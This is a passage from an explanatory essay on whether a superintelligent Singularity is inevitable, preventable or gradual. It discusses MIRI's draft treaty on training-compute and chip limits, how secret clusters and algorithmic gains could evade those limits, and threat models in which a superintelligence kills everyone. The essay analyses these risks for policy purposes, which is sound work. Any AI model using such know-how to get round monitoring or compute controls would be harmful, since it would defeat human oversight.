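| Starts at 2%, falls by 1% of itself each year | 28% | 13% | 13% |
| 1 in 51, then 1 in 52, then 1 in 53, and so on | 33% | 5% | 0% |

In the last case, the hazard falls towards zero, but so slowly that its sum over time grows without limit, so the event is still certain to happen eventually. An event is therefore certain to happen "sooner or later" only if its hazard does not fall towards zero, or does so very slowly.

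When Yudkowsky wrote that someone would do it whatever the safeguards, he was in effect saying that the hazard can't fall below some minimum. A decent reason to think so is that knowledge accumulates and makes each attempt easier than the last. But detecting attempts may get easier too. An institution that grew steadily better at preventing them could permanently lower the hazard, provided the institution lasted.

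A long period also does not remove doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that nobody can build one, and a 90 per cent chance that somebody can, with a 1 per cent chance of it happening each year if it has not happened already. The chance that nobody will have built one after 1,000 years is still about 10 per cent, nearly all of it from the possibility that nobody can.

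Past experience does little to show which case applies. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who studies the risk of nuclear war, treated each of the first 66 years of nuclear deterrence as a coin toss that came up "no war", and noted that it is hard to estimate the yearly risk from such a run. If the yearly risk were 1 per cent, 66 years without war would happen about half the time, and even at 4 per cent they would happen about 7 per cent of the time. Decades without a superintelligence are likewise compatible with very different yearly chances of one arriving, and they don't show how that chance will change.

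### The case for hurrying

We can put Yudkowsky's choice between a superweapon and a superintelligence in the same terms. If superintelligence has a constant yearly chance *a*, and a catastrophe that rules it out has a constant yearly chance *b*, the chance that superintelligence comes first is *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* at 1 per cent and *b* at 0.5 per cent, that is two-thirds. Doubling *a* to 2 per cent raises it to 80 per cent, which is the argument for hurrying.

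Halving *b* also raises it to 80 per cent, though, without any rush. Hurrying may also make a bad superintelligence more likely. If one built at the slower pace has a 10 per cent chance of being disastrous, the chance of a good outcome is 60 per cent. The faster pace gives a better chance only if the risk of disaster stays below 25 per cent. Yudkowsky's argument for speed therefore depends on how much extra time care takes, which he did not estimate.

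Yudkowsky also opposed delay because it would condemn many people now alive to die of old age. By his count, 150,000 people die every day. He also thought that the coercion needed for a long delay would drive the work into secrecy, probably into the hands of rogue states or terrorists.

He opposed bans even on nanotechnology, though he expected it to cause a war. Some enthusiasts loved AI and feared nanotechnology, and others the reverse. He wanted the two camps to agree not to sabotage each other, because otherwise people with less foresight would develop the technologies first. He also feared that a law against one technology would make it easier to pass laws against all of them, and he did not trust himself or anyone else to judge which technologies the future would need. He made an exception for stopping the spread of a dangerous technology that already existed, such as nuclear weapons.

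These points are fair against a ban by a few democracies acting alone, but weaker against an agreement that rivals can verify. A ban that drives a project underground may still slow it, because it is harder to hire people and buy equipment in secret. If an imperfect ban cut a constant annual chance of the Singularity from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the average wait would rise from 100 years to 200.

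### Everything important, in the end

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a more careful, conditional version of the long-run claim. It holds that if scientific and technological development "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that technology could provide within physical laws and material constraints. On this view, funding one field instead of another changes when people get a capability, but not whether they get it. They may reach a neglected capability by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. In the terms used above, Bostrom expects the hazard to rise as long as research continues.

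Bostrom named two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a capability but never do so, even though research in general continued. A world that permanently refused to build superintelligence while continuing with the rest of science would be an example of the second kind, so anyone who uses the conjecture to prove that such a refusal must fail is assuming what they set out to prove. Someone could also accept the conjecture but think that research will stop at some point.

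Bostrom's conjecture is much weaker than the determinism of Barnett and colleagues. He allows that a rerun of history might have no Industrial Revolution, only a slow trickle of inventions. He compares the future to a traveller whose position after one hour is hard to predict, but who will certainly be at her destination after five. The consequences of having all the important capabilities may depend on the order in which people developed them, laws and customs, individual choices and chance.

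He adds that people can have a capability and never use it. This distinction matters more for superintelligence than for most technologies. If the capability is knowing how to build a superintelligence, humanity could have it without ever building one, and the conjecture could be true without any Singularity. If it is the ability to solve problems far beyond human minds, people probably do not have it until something superintelligent exists.

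### Changing the order

The practical counterpart of the conjecture is differential technological development, which Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined as trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom reasoned that it is "probably impossible" to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for some technologies, such as chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on a self-replicating weapon could be fatal. People can affect how fast each technology develops and perhaps the sequence, though Bostrom noted that how far they can do so "depends on how we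 define 'we'".

For biotechnology, Bostrom wanted vaccines, sensors and protective equipment developed early and biological weapons as late as possible. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many countries could attack with it. In the extreme case where dangerous machines were much easier to build than defences against them, he thought a coalition should hold the technology back until the defences were ready, by force if persuasion failed. Changing the order in which technologies arrive may therefore require some of the same coercion as a ban, at least for a time.

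Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies to develop early. He thought people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could help with other dangers by advising on policy and designing defences against nanotechnology. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

Even if superintelligence and nanotechnology are both certain to arrive, their order could matter a great deal. Suppose superintelligence carries a 30 per cent risk of disaster whenever it comes, and nanotechnology carries a 20 per cent risk if it comes first but only 5 per cent if a superintelligence is there to help. Humanity's chance of surviving both is then 56 per cent if nanotechnology comes first and about 67 per cent if superintelligence does. But if developing nanotechnology first gives researchers time to cut the risk from superintelligence to 10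 per cent, the chance of surviving both in that order rises to 72 per cent, which makes it the better order.

Bostrom gave preparation more weight in *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguishes state risks from step risks. State risks, such as asteroids and nuclear arsenals, grow with the time spent in a dangerous situation, which is a reason to hurry. The arrival of superintelligence is a step risk, meaning that the danger comes from the transition itself, and making it quickly does not in itself make it safer. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university outline of the book's argument, lists slowing machine superintelligence as a policy to consider, along with the general principle of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones.

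It is often hard to say which technologies are protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that many people today would put superintelligence on the list, and suspects that such lists partly reflect what people are worried about at the time, which in 2002 was nanotechnology. He also points out that a superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders. If it raised the risk from nanotechnology to 40 per cent in the example above, developing superintelligence first would cut the chance of survival to 42 per cent.

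Nielsen's other cases include a missile shield, which sounds defensive but might tempt its owner to strike first, and brain–computer interfaces, which were part of Vinge's programme. Some well-informed people told him that the interfaces are obviously defensive because they would help people keep up with AI, while others said they are obviously dangerous because a company or government could use them to control people. He is more confident about existing technologies such as flame-retardant building materials. So the principle is least reliable for technologies that do not exist yet, which are the ones it was meant for.

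### Telephones and the iPhone

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, has a simpler way to separate what is fixed from what is open. In *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, on his website The Technium, he distinguishes two senses of "inevitable". In the weak sense, a technology is inevitable if someone will build it at least once, which is true of almost anything that can be built. In the strong sense, it must also spread widely and persist whatever billions of people choose.

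Kelly's example is the picture phone. An artist drew one in 1878, the German post office demonstrated prototypes in 1938, and AT&T showed a working model at the 1964 World's Fair in New York. AT&T later sold a commercial service, but it peaked at about 500 subscribers and the company dropped it for lack of interest. When Kelly was writing, 45 years after the fair, he could call his daughter in Shanghai by video but thought the practice had still not become common, though it has since. In 1975, or even in 2009, someone could reasonably have said that the picture phone was not inevitable in the strong sense, so such a judgment depends heavily on when someone makes it.

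Kelly thinks three forces shape technology: physical law together with the tendencies of complex systems, the momentum of earlier inventions, and people's choices. The first makes the broad kinds of technology inevitable, and the other two settle the particulars. Every industrial society would have had electricity, but the current, voltage or patent rules might have been different. As Kelly puts it, "Telephones were inevitable, but the iPhone isn't." In the Smithsonian Magazine interview *Wired Founder Kevin Kelly On the Technologies That Will Dominate Our Future*, he said the internet was also bound to come but could be open or closed. He thinks people can steer a technology only by using it, and that prohibition does not work. In a 1995 *Harper's Magazine* debate, excerpted by Elon University, he told people who wanted to stay out of the network that they could be "Noble, but marginal,"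 like the Amish.

The particulars of a technology can matter more than its kind. Kelly's best evidence, in *Progression of the Inevitable*, comes from the Second World War, when six isolated teams, three in the United States and one each in France, Germany and the Soviet Union, found the formula for calculating whether a nuclear chain reaction would sustain itself. The physicist Spencer Weart compared their versions and found that the teams used different notation and assumptions. Four of them largely treated the formula as theory, while two built it into their experiments, and one of those two went on to make a bomb. These differences helped determine who had nuclear weapons in 1945, but not whether the weapons would exist, since the Soviet Union, Britain and France all had bombs by 1960.

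Kelly's distinction is less useful for a technology nobody has built, because the line between a kind and a particular version depends on how one describes the technology. He considered the electric light inevitable, but not a bulb with a carbonised bamboo filament. A superintelligence that obeys people could be described as a particular version of superintelligence, or as a different kind that may never exist. Kelly proposes testing whether a technology fits about a dozen long-run trends, such as growing complexity, diversity and sentience. But he drew those trends from the only history available, and they are loose enough to fit many rival designs. The test would favour machine minds of some sort, but it wouldn't show whether they would be good for anyone.

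### Whether competition fixes the particulars too

Vinge argues that rivals will favour unrestricted machines over safe ones, and Barnett and colleagues argue for a broader determinism. Both arguments are a problem for anyone who thinks people can choose the kind of Singularity they get.

In an appendix to *Existential Risks*, Bostrom extended the worry to the period after the transition. Machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so evolution among them would be very fast. Minds that spent resources on unproductive things that people value, such as play, would grow more slowly than minds that did not. Unless someone enforced property rights almost perfectly, the slower ones might die out. A society could protect them by taxing the others, but it would then fall behind societies without such a tax. Bostrom concluded that the only escape might be coordination at the highest level,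 for instance under a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. He offered this as a suggestive story rather than a proof.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago answers Barnett and colleagues with cases in which people did not converge on the same technology or changed the order in which technologies arrived. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts, but Drago replies that people can push a barrow, and that the Incas had llamas and used them as pack animals. Governments and investors paid for renewable energy for years before it could compete with coal, as it now can. The Apollo programme put people on the Moon long before any company had a reason to go. AI got early support from donors to OpenAI who did not expect a return.

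The wheel is the least useful of these examples, since nobody knows whether the Aztecs decided against carts, and leaving an invention unused is not the same as steering it. Apollo and renewable energy are better evidence, because in both cases people deliberately advanced a technology. Barnett and colleagues would reply that energy is easy to steer because one source can replace another, while nothing replaces a nuclear weapon. Drago answers that fossil fuels had no good replacement either until people paid to develop one. He also objects that no evidence could refute the claim if every technology people manage to steer counts as not decisive enough.

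The disagreement is largely about how much capability a builder would give up by making the better kind of machine. If two designs perform equally well, competition favours neither, and people are free to choose between them. A fixed disadvantage may also be bearable. A careful builder whose machine is always 10 per cent less capable stays the same proportion behind and can survive with a loyal market or a head start. Slower improvement is much worse. If careless designs improve by 50 per cent a year and careful ones by 40 per cent, the careless ones are about twice as capable after ten years. In an intelligence explosion that gap would widen very quickly, and then only an agreement among the builders, or a lead long enough to finish first, would protect the careful design.

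Drago thinks the room for choice is also shrinking. Companies have the most reason to build AI that assists workers while workers still earn money to spend on it. Once machines have replaced enough workers, the market for such AI may never recover. If so, people would have to choose early, and their choice would matter only if its effects lasted, as they would under Bostrom's "track hypothesis".

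## The case that it can be refused or long postponed

People who hope to choose the kind of Singularity they get still expect one. Others, like Wolcomb in 1999, have wanted to stop it. The most detailed plan to do so comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky himself argued in 2000 that trying to suppress a technology only makes things worse.

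### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky compared suppressing technologies to steering a car by shooting out its tyres. He joked that regulators, given their way, would have kept cars off the roads to protect jobs in the saddle industry. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that the joke was his father's and described a childhood in which the people who wanted to regulate technology were plainly the bad guys. On his website, he now calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

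In March 2023, 1,125 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed a letter asking for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky thought the letter did not go far enough, Business Insider reported. His article in *Time*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments. He wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to enforce it. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach the abilities it had by then, and he thought making superhuman intelligence safe could take at least half as long.

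In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, would cause human extinction. This leaves open the possibility that people might one day know how to build one safely.

Two of his premises had changed. In 2000 he was relying on a superintelligence to have a conscience. He knew that it might instead break people up "into spare atoms", which he did not expect then but does now. He had also thought delay pointless because a later generation would face the same options, but if safety takes decades of research, that generation will have a better one.

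He kept other premises. In 2000 he rejected the idea that the first group to build a superintelligence would rule the universe while everyone else was left out. He expected its effects to reach all human beings alike. The title of the 2025 book likewise claims that death would reach everyone. He also still believes that a partial ban would fail, which is partly why he asks for a halt in every country, backed by force.

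### Why slowing down looks impossible

A few months before the *Time* article, Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, found it odd that people around her who feared AI were willing to try designing a godlike machine of perfect goodness, but thought it too ambitious to persuade others not to build a dangerous one. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) went through their reasons. Grace had no strong view on whether any particular measure was wise. By "slowing down" she meant anything from a fall in funding to a halt on some kinds of work until people could be confident that the work was safe.

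Some of these people thought the world has to follow a set technological path. Grace replied that the world pursues very few of the technologies open to it. Nobody makes machines that only harm their owners, and a superintelligence that would probably kill its makers is such a machine. People might build one by mistake, but no deep economic force pushes them to do so. She thought the economic pressure was often weak even for valuable inventions. Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, and nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

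Penicillin is a poor guide to superhuman AI, which many rich companies are already trying to build. The argument about harmful machines is stronger, but it depends on the builders believing that the machines would harm them.

Grace also challenged the assumption that coordination means a world agreement that everyone has a reason to break. She pointed out that people everywhere avoid eating sand, because hardly anyone would gain by eating it. Few people wear Victorian clothes in public, even if they find them handsome, because it would look strange. Warnings, stigma and similar laws in different countries could restrain AI research in the same way, without a treaty. This could certainly slow the work, but the restraint would be more fragile than a fashion, because one superintelligence would be enough to end it.

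People also told Grace that slowing down meant losing an arms race. She answered with games much like the one described earlier, in which the reason to race disappears once the danger is large enough. She also built a model whose main feature is that each side's safety research partly protects the other. In that model, going slowly is best even though the rival is racing and the danger is fairly small.

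A simplified version shows why. Suppose that a superintelligence built without safety work goes badly 14 per cent of the time, and that the rival, if it won, would waste a good outcome 5 per cent of the time. If both sides race and each has an even chance of winning, the outcome is good about 84 per cent of the time. If one side does only safety research, the rival always wins. But if half of that research carries over to the rival's system, the danger falls to 7 per cent and the chance of a good outcome rises to 88 per cent. If less than about a sixth carries over, because the rival cannot use the research or does not, racing gives the better odds.

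Grace's friends doubted that anyone could persuade enough people. She replied that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys already gave AI a 5 to 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity, and that drivers and other strangers she talked to were often worried too. These conversations are weak evidence, but polls have since found similar concern. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites one in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But people can tell a pollster this without giving anything up. In the autumn of 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba was promoting a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

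Grace also objected to how Americans used the word "we" when they said that "we" could not slow down because China would go ahead. If that is the only obstacle, China is very well placed to propose a mutual slowdown, and somebody could suggest to people there that they do so.

Her most general complaint was that people treat every force as either zero or unlimited. They count a delay as no delay if it cannot last forever, and they call a rule worthless if it would miss one project. Barnett and colleagues do something similar when they say that barriers only delay the stream.

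### Choosing as a civilisation

Drago calls their view "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. He objects that it excuses people from blame for speeding up a technology they expect to do harm. He adds that Marx considered the revolution a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet to help start it. He argues that people who really believed their cause was inevitable would not need to recruit for it.

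This last point doesn't work. A person can, like Clemmensen, believe that an event is certain and still want it to come sooner. But someone who works to bring it forward is responsible for any harm the earlier date causes.

Drago's observation that very few people can advance the frontier of AI is more useful. This scarcity is why Meta reportedly offered one researcher a billion dollars and, when the researcher refused, half a billion more. If progress depends on so few people, their choices could change a good deal. Drago wants them to build other things, such as AI systems loyal to individual users or powerful tools for narrow fields, but does not call for a halt.

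Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects instead that Barnett and colleagues leave out the possibility that people will get better at acting together. Humanity is not very coordinated today, but Kulveit thinks the trend is towards more deliberate action, and that an "intentional civilization" could choose which technologies to pursue. If so, the history of uncoordinated societies is a poor guide to what a coordinated one would do. Kulveit does not demonstrate that this trend exists. Kulveit also expects a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build machines that make human labour worthless.

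### What a treaty would have to do

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty of fifteen articles to show what a coordinated refusal might look like. Its four authors, who all work at MIRI, acknowledge that no government currently has the political will to sign the treaty.

The United States and China would lead the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want every country to join, and would reward those that do with access to AI infrastructure and threaten the others with sanctions. The United States and China would form an executive council, which could add members later. It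 would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body.

The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

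The upper limit is below what some developers had already used by 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models, but developers could do only limited further training on them and could not train larger ones.

A second limit makes the first enforceable. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are Nvidia chips made for AI, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations at full speed, or four years at a more realistic half speed. Anyone trying to break the first limit in secret would therefore need either years or a much larger hidden cluster.

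Governments would look for existing chips by combining sales records, electricity use, satellite images and tips from whistleblowers, who could claim asylum. New chips are easier to track because a few factories make nearly all of them. If the council suspected a hidden site, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but it would not have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

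The treaty would also ban research that makes AI more capable or training cheaper. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and think that only hundreds are critical, which is consistent with Drago's point about talent.

If a country broke the rules, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, but could go on to sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres. They could do the same to countries that never signed. This part of the proposal is the closest to Yudkowsky's article in *Time*. It also makes the proposal much harder to achieve than persuading people to avoid something plainly bad for them, such as eating sand.

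### Prevention or delay

The draft treaty has no end date, but Scher and colleagues intend it to be temporary. The last of the six stages in their plan is the safe introduction of superintelligence. They suggest that before lifting the limits, governments might require years of demonstrated success in alignment (research aimed at making AI systems act as people intend), controls on misuse, and a single, internationally monitored project. They think this could take decades. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), most proposals for limiting AI include an end because a permanent limit would mean giving up AI's benefits too.

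So even the most thorough plan for refusing the Singularity is a plan to postpone it, though the postponement could become permanent. The council acts by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the limits in place for as long as both remained members. People might also decide that they prefer a world without superintelligence.

A member could also leave, but it would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Other countries could still attack it if it resumed the work. Scher and colleagues admit that this may not be enough, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let each power permanently shut off the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

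If the treaty held the risk of a superintelligence at 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through 50 years without one would be about 61 per cent. Preventing one permanently would require the yearly risk to keep falling, and several trends push it up.

The growing supply of chips makes a long pause harder to maintain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a planned five-year pause by the United States and China, beginning in 2035. In its main estimate, a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because most of the rival's progress came from what spread from the leader. But computing power keeps growing during the pause even if everyone complies. A secret project therefore needs less and less time to match the most advanced AI from before the pause, and the other side has less time to respond.

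The same growth speeds up progress after a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that a laboratory that resumes with more computing power passes later milestones faster than it would have without stopping. If computing power doubled every year, a laboratory would return from a five-year pause with 32 times as much. The pause would then delay the Singularity by less than five years, unless researchers had used the time to learn to make it safe and governments insisted that developers apply what they had learned. MIRI's draft would ban the design of more efficient chips but would let factories keep making existing kinds.

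### When the limits stop working

Better algorithms are a greater threat to the treaty than more chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) objects that, even if a treaty is verifiable and states accept the monitoring, better algorithms will probably let people build a superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. After three years at that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 4 × 10²². The 16 unmonitored chips, running at half speed, could train it in under two months.

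Other estimates are much higher. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) gives a range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. (Barnett, who also helped write the treaty, is not the Matthew Barnett of Mechanize.) At the top of that range, one year of progress would let the same cluster train the model in under a month.

In reply, MIRI proposes restricting the research itself, and Peter Barnett thinks governments would need to do so to hold AI back for more than a few months. Inspectors would find this restriction the hardest to check. Scher and colleagues concede that developing a forbidden idea may take only a few people and ordinary computers, whereas a forbidden training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. They also note that people learn from far less data than present AI systems do, so methods much more efficient than today's probably exist. And as AI systems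 take over more of the research, monitoring human researchers will reveal less.

A treaty might also come too late. Training a leading model can take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The largest open models fit in about a terabyte, so anyone who has one can copy it onto an ordinary disk. If someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, its owner could not prove to a rival that every copy had been deleted. Governments would then have to control the use of small clusters everywhere. Peter Barnett therefore advises them to start tracking chips now, even if they are unsure whether they will ever want a halt, because nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late.

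These difficulties are very serious for a permanent ban but less so for a delay of years or decades, because even imperfect research restrictions would slow the fall in computing needs. If the yearly improvement were 1.5-fold instead of threefold, the treaty would weaken as much in about eight years as it otherwise would in three.

### The costs of enforcement and delay

Critics fear that the powers needed to enforce the limits could be used for other purposes. The draft would let governments track researchers' careers, inspect private computers and attack other countries' data centres, and it would give two states a veto over the rules. Scher and colleagues accept that rulers could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people with unrivalled power. They would keep the restrictions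 narrow and have several countries oversee them.

The comparison is reasonable for the first years of a treaty, when inspectors would mostly visit large data centres. It weakens as better algorithms make smaller machines dangerous. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumer computers might not be possible and would certainly not be morally desirable. They see this as a reason to restrict research early. If those restrictions failed, governments would have to choose between much more intrusive surveillance and giving up the limits.

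Delay would also mean more deaths if superintelligence could cure disease and ageing. Yudkowsky's daily death count adds up to about 55 million a year, though an earlier superintelligence could have prevented only some of those deaths. The draft treaty reduces the loss a little by leaving existing models in use and allowing exceptions for medical systems. Grace grants that a later utopia would be fine for future generations but that people now alive could die before it arrives, and suspects that this tempts some of them to hurry. Yudkowsky once opposed delay because of such deaths, but he now expects the first superintelligence to kill everyone, in which case building it sooner would save nobody.

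## The case that no single transition is coming

People who want to halt the Singularity and people who think nobody can halt it usually agree that it would be a single event. Burkhead instead expected a long series of changes. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have since made stronger arguments for similar views. Vinge also considered that he might be wrong, and described how people could tell.

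### The signs Vinge told people to watch for

*Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* describes Vinge's method of keeping several scenarios in mind and looking for early symptoms of each. In 1993 he took a levelling-off in hardware as the symptom that the Singularity would not happen, but by 1998 he was more worried about software. In his replies to critics that year, he imagined analysts in 2050 explaining why it was always obvious that nobody would build a machine equal to a human mind. They might cite "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Under the Counterpoint, which Vinge did not claim was true, software effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. A millionfold improvement in hardware would then improve software only twice as much as a thousandfold improvement would.

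He also said he would bet on the Counterpoint if programmers went on specifying every step of what their systems did. If they turned to looser methods borrowed from biology, he thought the Singularity was probably on its way, and that in ten or fifteen years animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems.

*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) describes an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which nerds in old people's homes in 2040 are asking where the Singularity is. In this scenario, large software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Human air traffic controllers occasionally guide two aircraft into each other, but a bug in a fully automatic system could send a dozen to the same point. Buyers lose interest in faster chips because nobody can use them properly, so manufacturers slow down and Moore's law ends, even though no physical barrier is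 in sight.

| Vinge's sign | What it points to | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers still specify every step | Failure | Developers train the strongest AI systems on data instead |
| Projects in full automation collapse | Failure | Some do, but driverless cars carry passengers |
| Demand for better hardware falls | Failure | AI companies buy all the chips they can get |
| Chips stop improving for no physical reason | Failure | Progress in shrinking transistors has slowed, largely for physical and financial reasons |
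| Nobody can write software to exploit huge databases | Failure | Language models learn from huge collections of text |
| Machines take over higher and higher-level jobs | Approach | This has begun, most visibly in programming |
| Technological unemployment persists | Approach | Not yet clear in any whole economy |

Nearly all the signs of failure that Vinge listed are absent. Neural networks, whose design loosely follows the brain, took over much of AI research in the 2010s, about when he had suggested. But his list covers only one kind of failure, in which no one manages to write the software, so it can't be used to identify a world where machines keep improving without ever making a sudden break.

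Vinge did not think a world without a Singularity would be safe. The futures he sketched in 2007 included a return to nuclear confrontation, a long golden age with a smaller, richer population, and a "Wheel of Time" in which civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He found the last much more plausible than the golden age. So even people who were sure that no Singularity was coming would have had dangers to prepare for, and he wanted them to start by making space travel cheap enough for settlements beyond Earth.

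### Whether each improvement is harder than the last

Hanson's own contribution to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* challenged an assumption behind the intelligence explosion, that making a mind smarter never gets harder. Some people who assume this picture an engineer that repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1 per cent smarter, with each improvement making the next redesign quicker.

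Some invented figures show how much depends on this. In each case, the first redesign takes a month. If later redesigns are no harder, the time each takes shrinks so fast that an unlimited number fit into 101 months, and the engineer becomes infinitely intelligent. If each redesign is 1 per cent harder than the last, every one takes a month, and after 101 months the engineer is about 2.7 times as intelligent as at the start. If each is 2 per cent harder, the redesigns take longer and longer, and the engineer's intelligence has only doubled by then.

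Hanson thought such tasks do get harder, because people make the easy improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and extra years of schooling eventually add less. Average IQ scores rose a great deal over the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers made engineers far more capable, yet chips did not improve any faster, because designing them became harder too. He added that a cleverer or faster worker produces a single jump in output, not permanently faster growth.

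Hanson expected human minds running on computers to appear within about a century, and thought they could bring spurts of economic growth. His comparison with engineers is weaker now than it was in 1998, when people set the pace because they did most of the designing and used computers for the calculations. AI systems can now write programs and run experiments with little supervision, and a company can add more of them as fast as it can get the chips. That could turn his single jump into a series of jumps, though the problems would still get harder.

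The philosopher David Thorstad develops this objection most fully in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the claim that self-improving machines will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts the growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold in just under eighteen, and then approaches infinity within days. Thorstad thinks a claim like that is very improbable at the outset and needs correspondingly strong evidence.

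Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back, so the easy ones are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the output of each unit of chip research fell to about an eighteenth of what it had been, and chipmakers kept Moore's law going only by spending vastly more money and labour. Thorstad thinks cleverer researchers would face the same problem, because research has slowed as the easy discoveries have been used up, not because researchers have changed.

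He also argues that one slow step can hold up a whole process. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole runs at most ten times faster. Making better hardware involves mining, building factories and generating power, and he doubts that anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. Hardware also has physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together makes chips overheat.

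These are good reasons to doubt an explosion that finishes within days, but they don't rule out a tenfold speed-up, which would be enough for Forethought's century of inventions in a decade. Besides benefiting from smaller transistors, AI developers have made progress by buying more chips and finding ways to train equally able models with less computing.

Thorstad's last reason is close to Murphy's Counterpoint, and he supports it with evidence. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence instead grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in the 50 years to 2022, which he finds hard to take seriously.

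Whether a linear gain is modest or impressive depends on the scale. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player 800 points above should score about a hundred. Steady gains in rating therefore multiply a player's odds. Chess programs made such gains for decades and surpassed every human champion. By late 2026 AI systems had also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Slow returns on computing power have not kept machines below the human level in these fields, and Thorstad's argument does not imply that they must in others.

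Thorstad is more successful against Chalmers, who holds that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's evidence is that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Alan Turing to design a computer when an average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that Turing worked when the field was new and easy discoveries remained, so the example is little evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. Turing's advantage also wasn't only intelligence, since some equally intelligent contemporaries could not have designed what he did.

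Thorstad's case is therefore strong against anyone who takes an intelligence explosion for granted, but much weaker against the Singularity in Vinge's sense, which may happen slowly.

### Whether institutions set the pace

Max More, one of the founders of the Extropian movement, was sure in 1998 that people would eventually build machines with human-level intelligence. But he expected a "Surge" instead of a Singularity. He doubted that far greater intelligence would follow quickly, or that it would transform the world within weeks if it did. He pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence and have not worked out how to make themselves much cleverer. A machine that thought like a person but much faster would still have to wait for the results of experiments. It would also need money and the cooperation of people and companies that worked at their usual speed. Businesses had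 used computers for decades before measures of productivity began to show the benefits, because they first had to reorganise their work.

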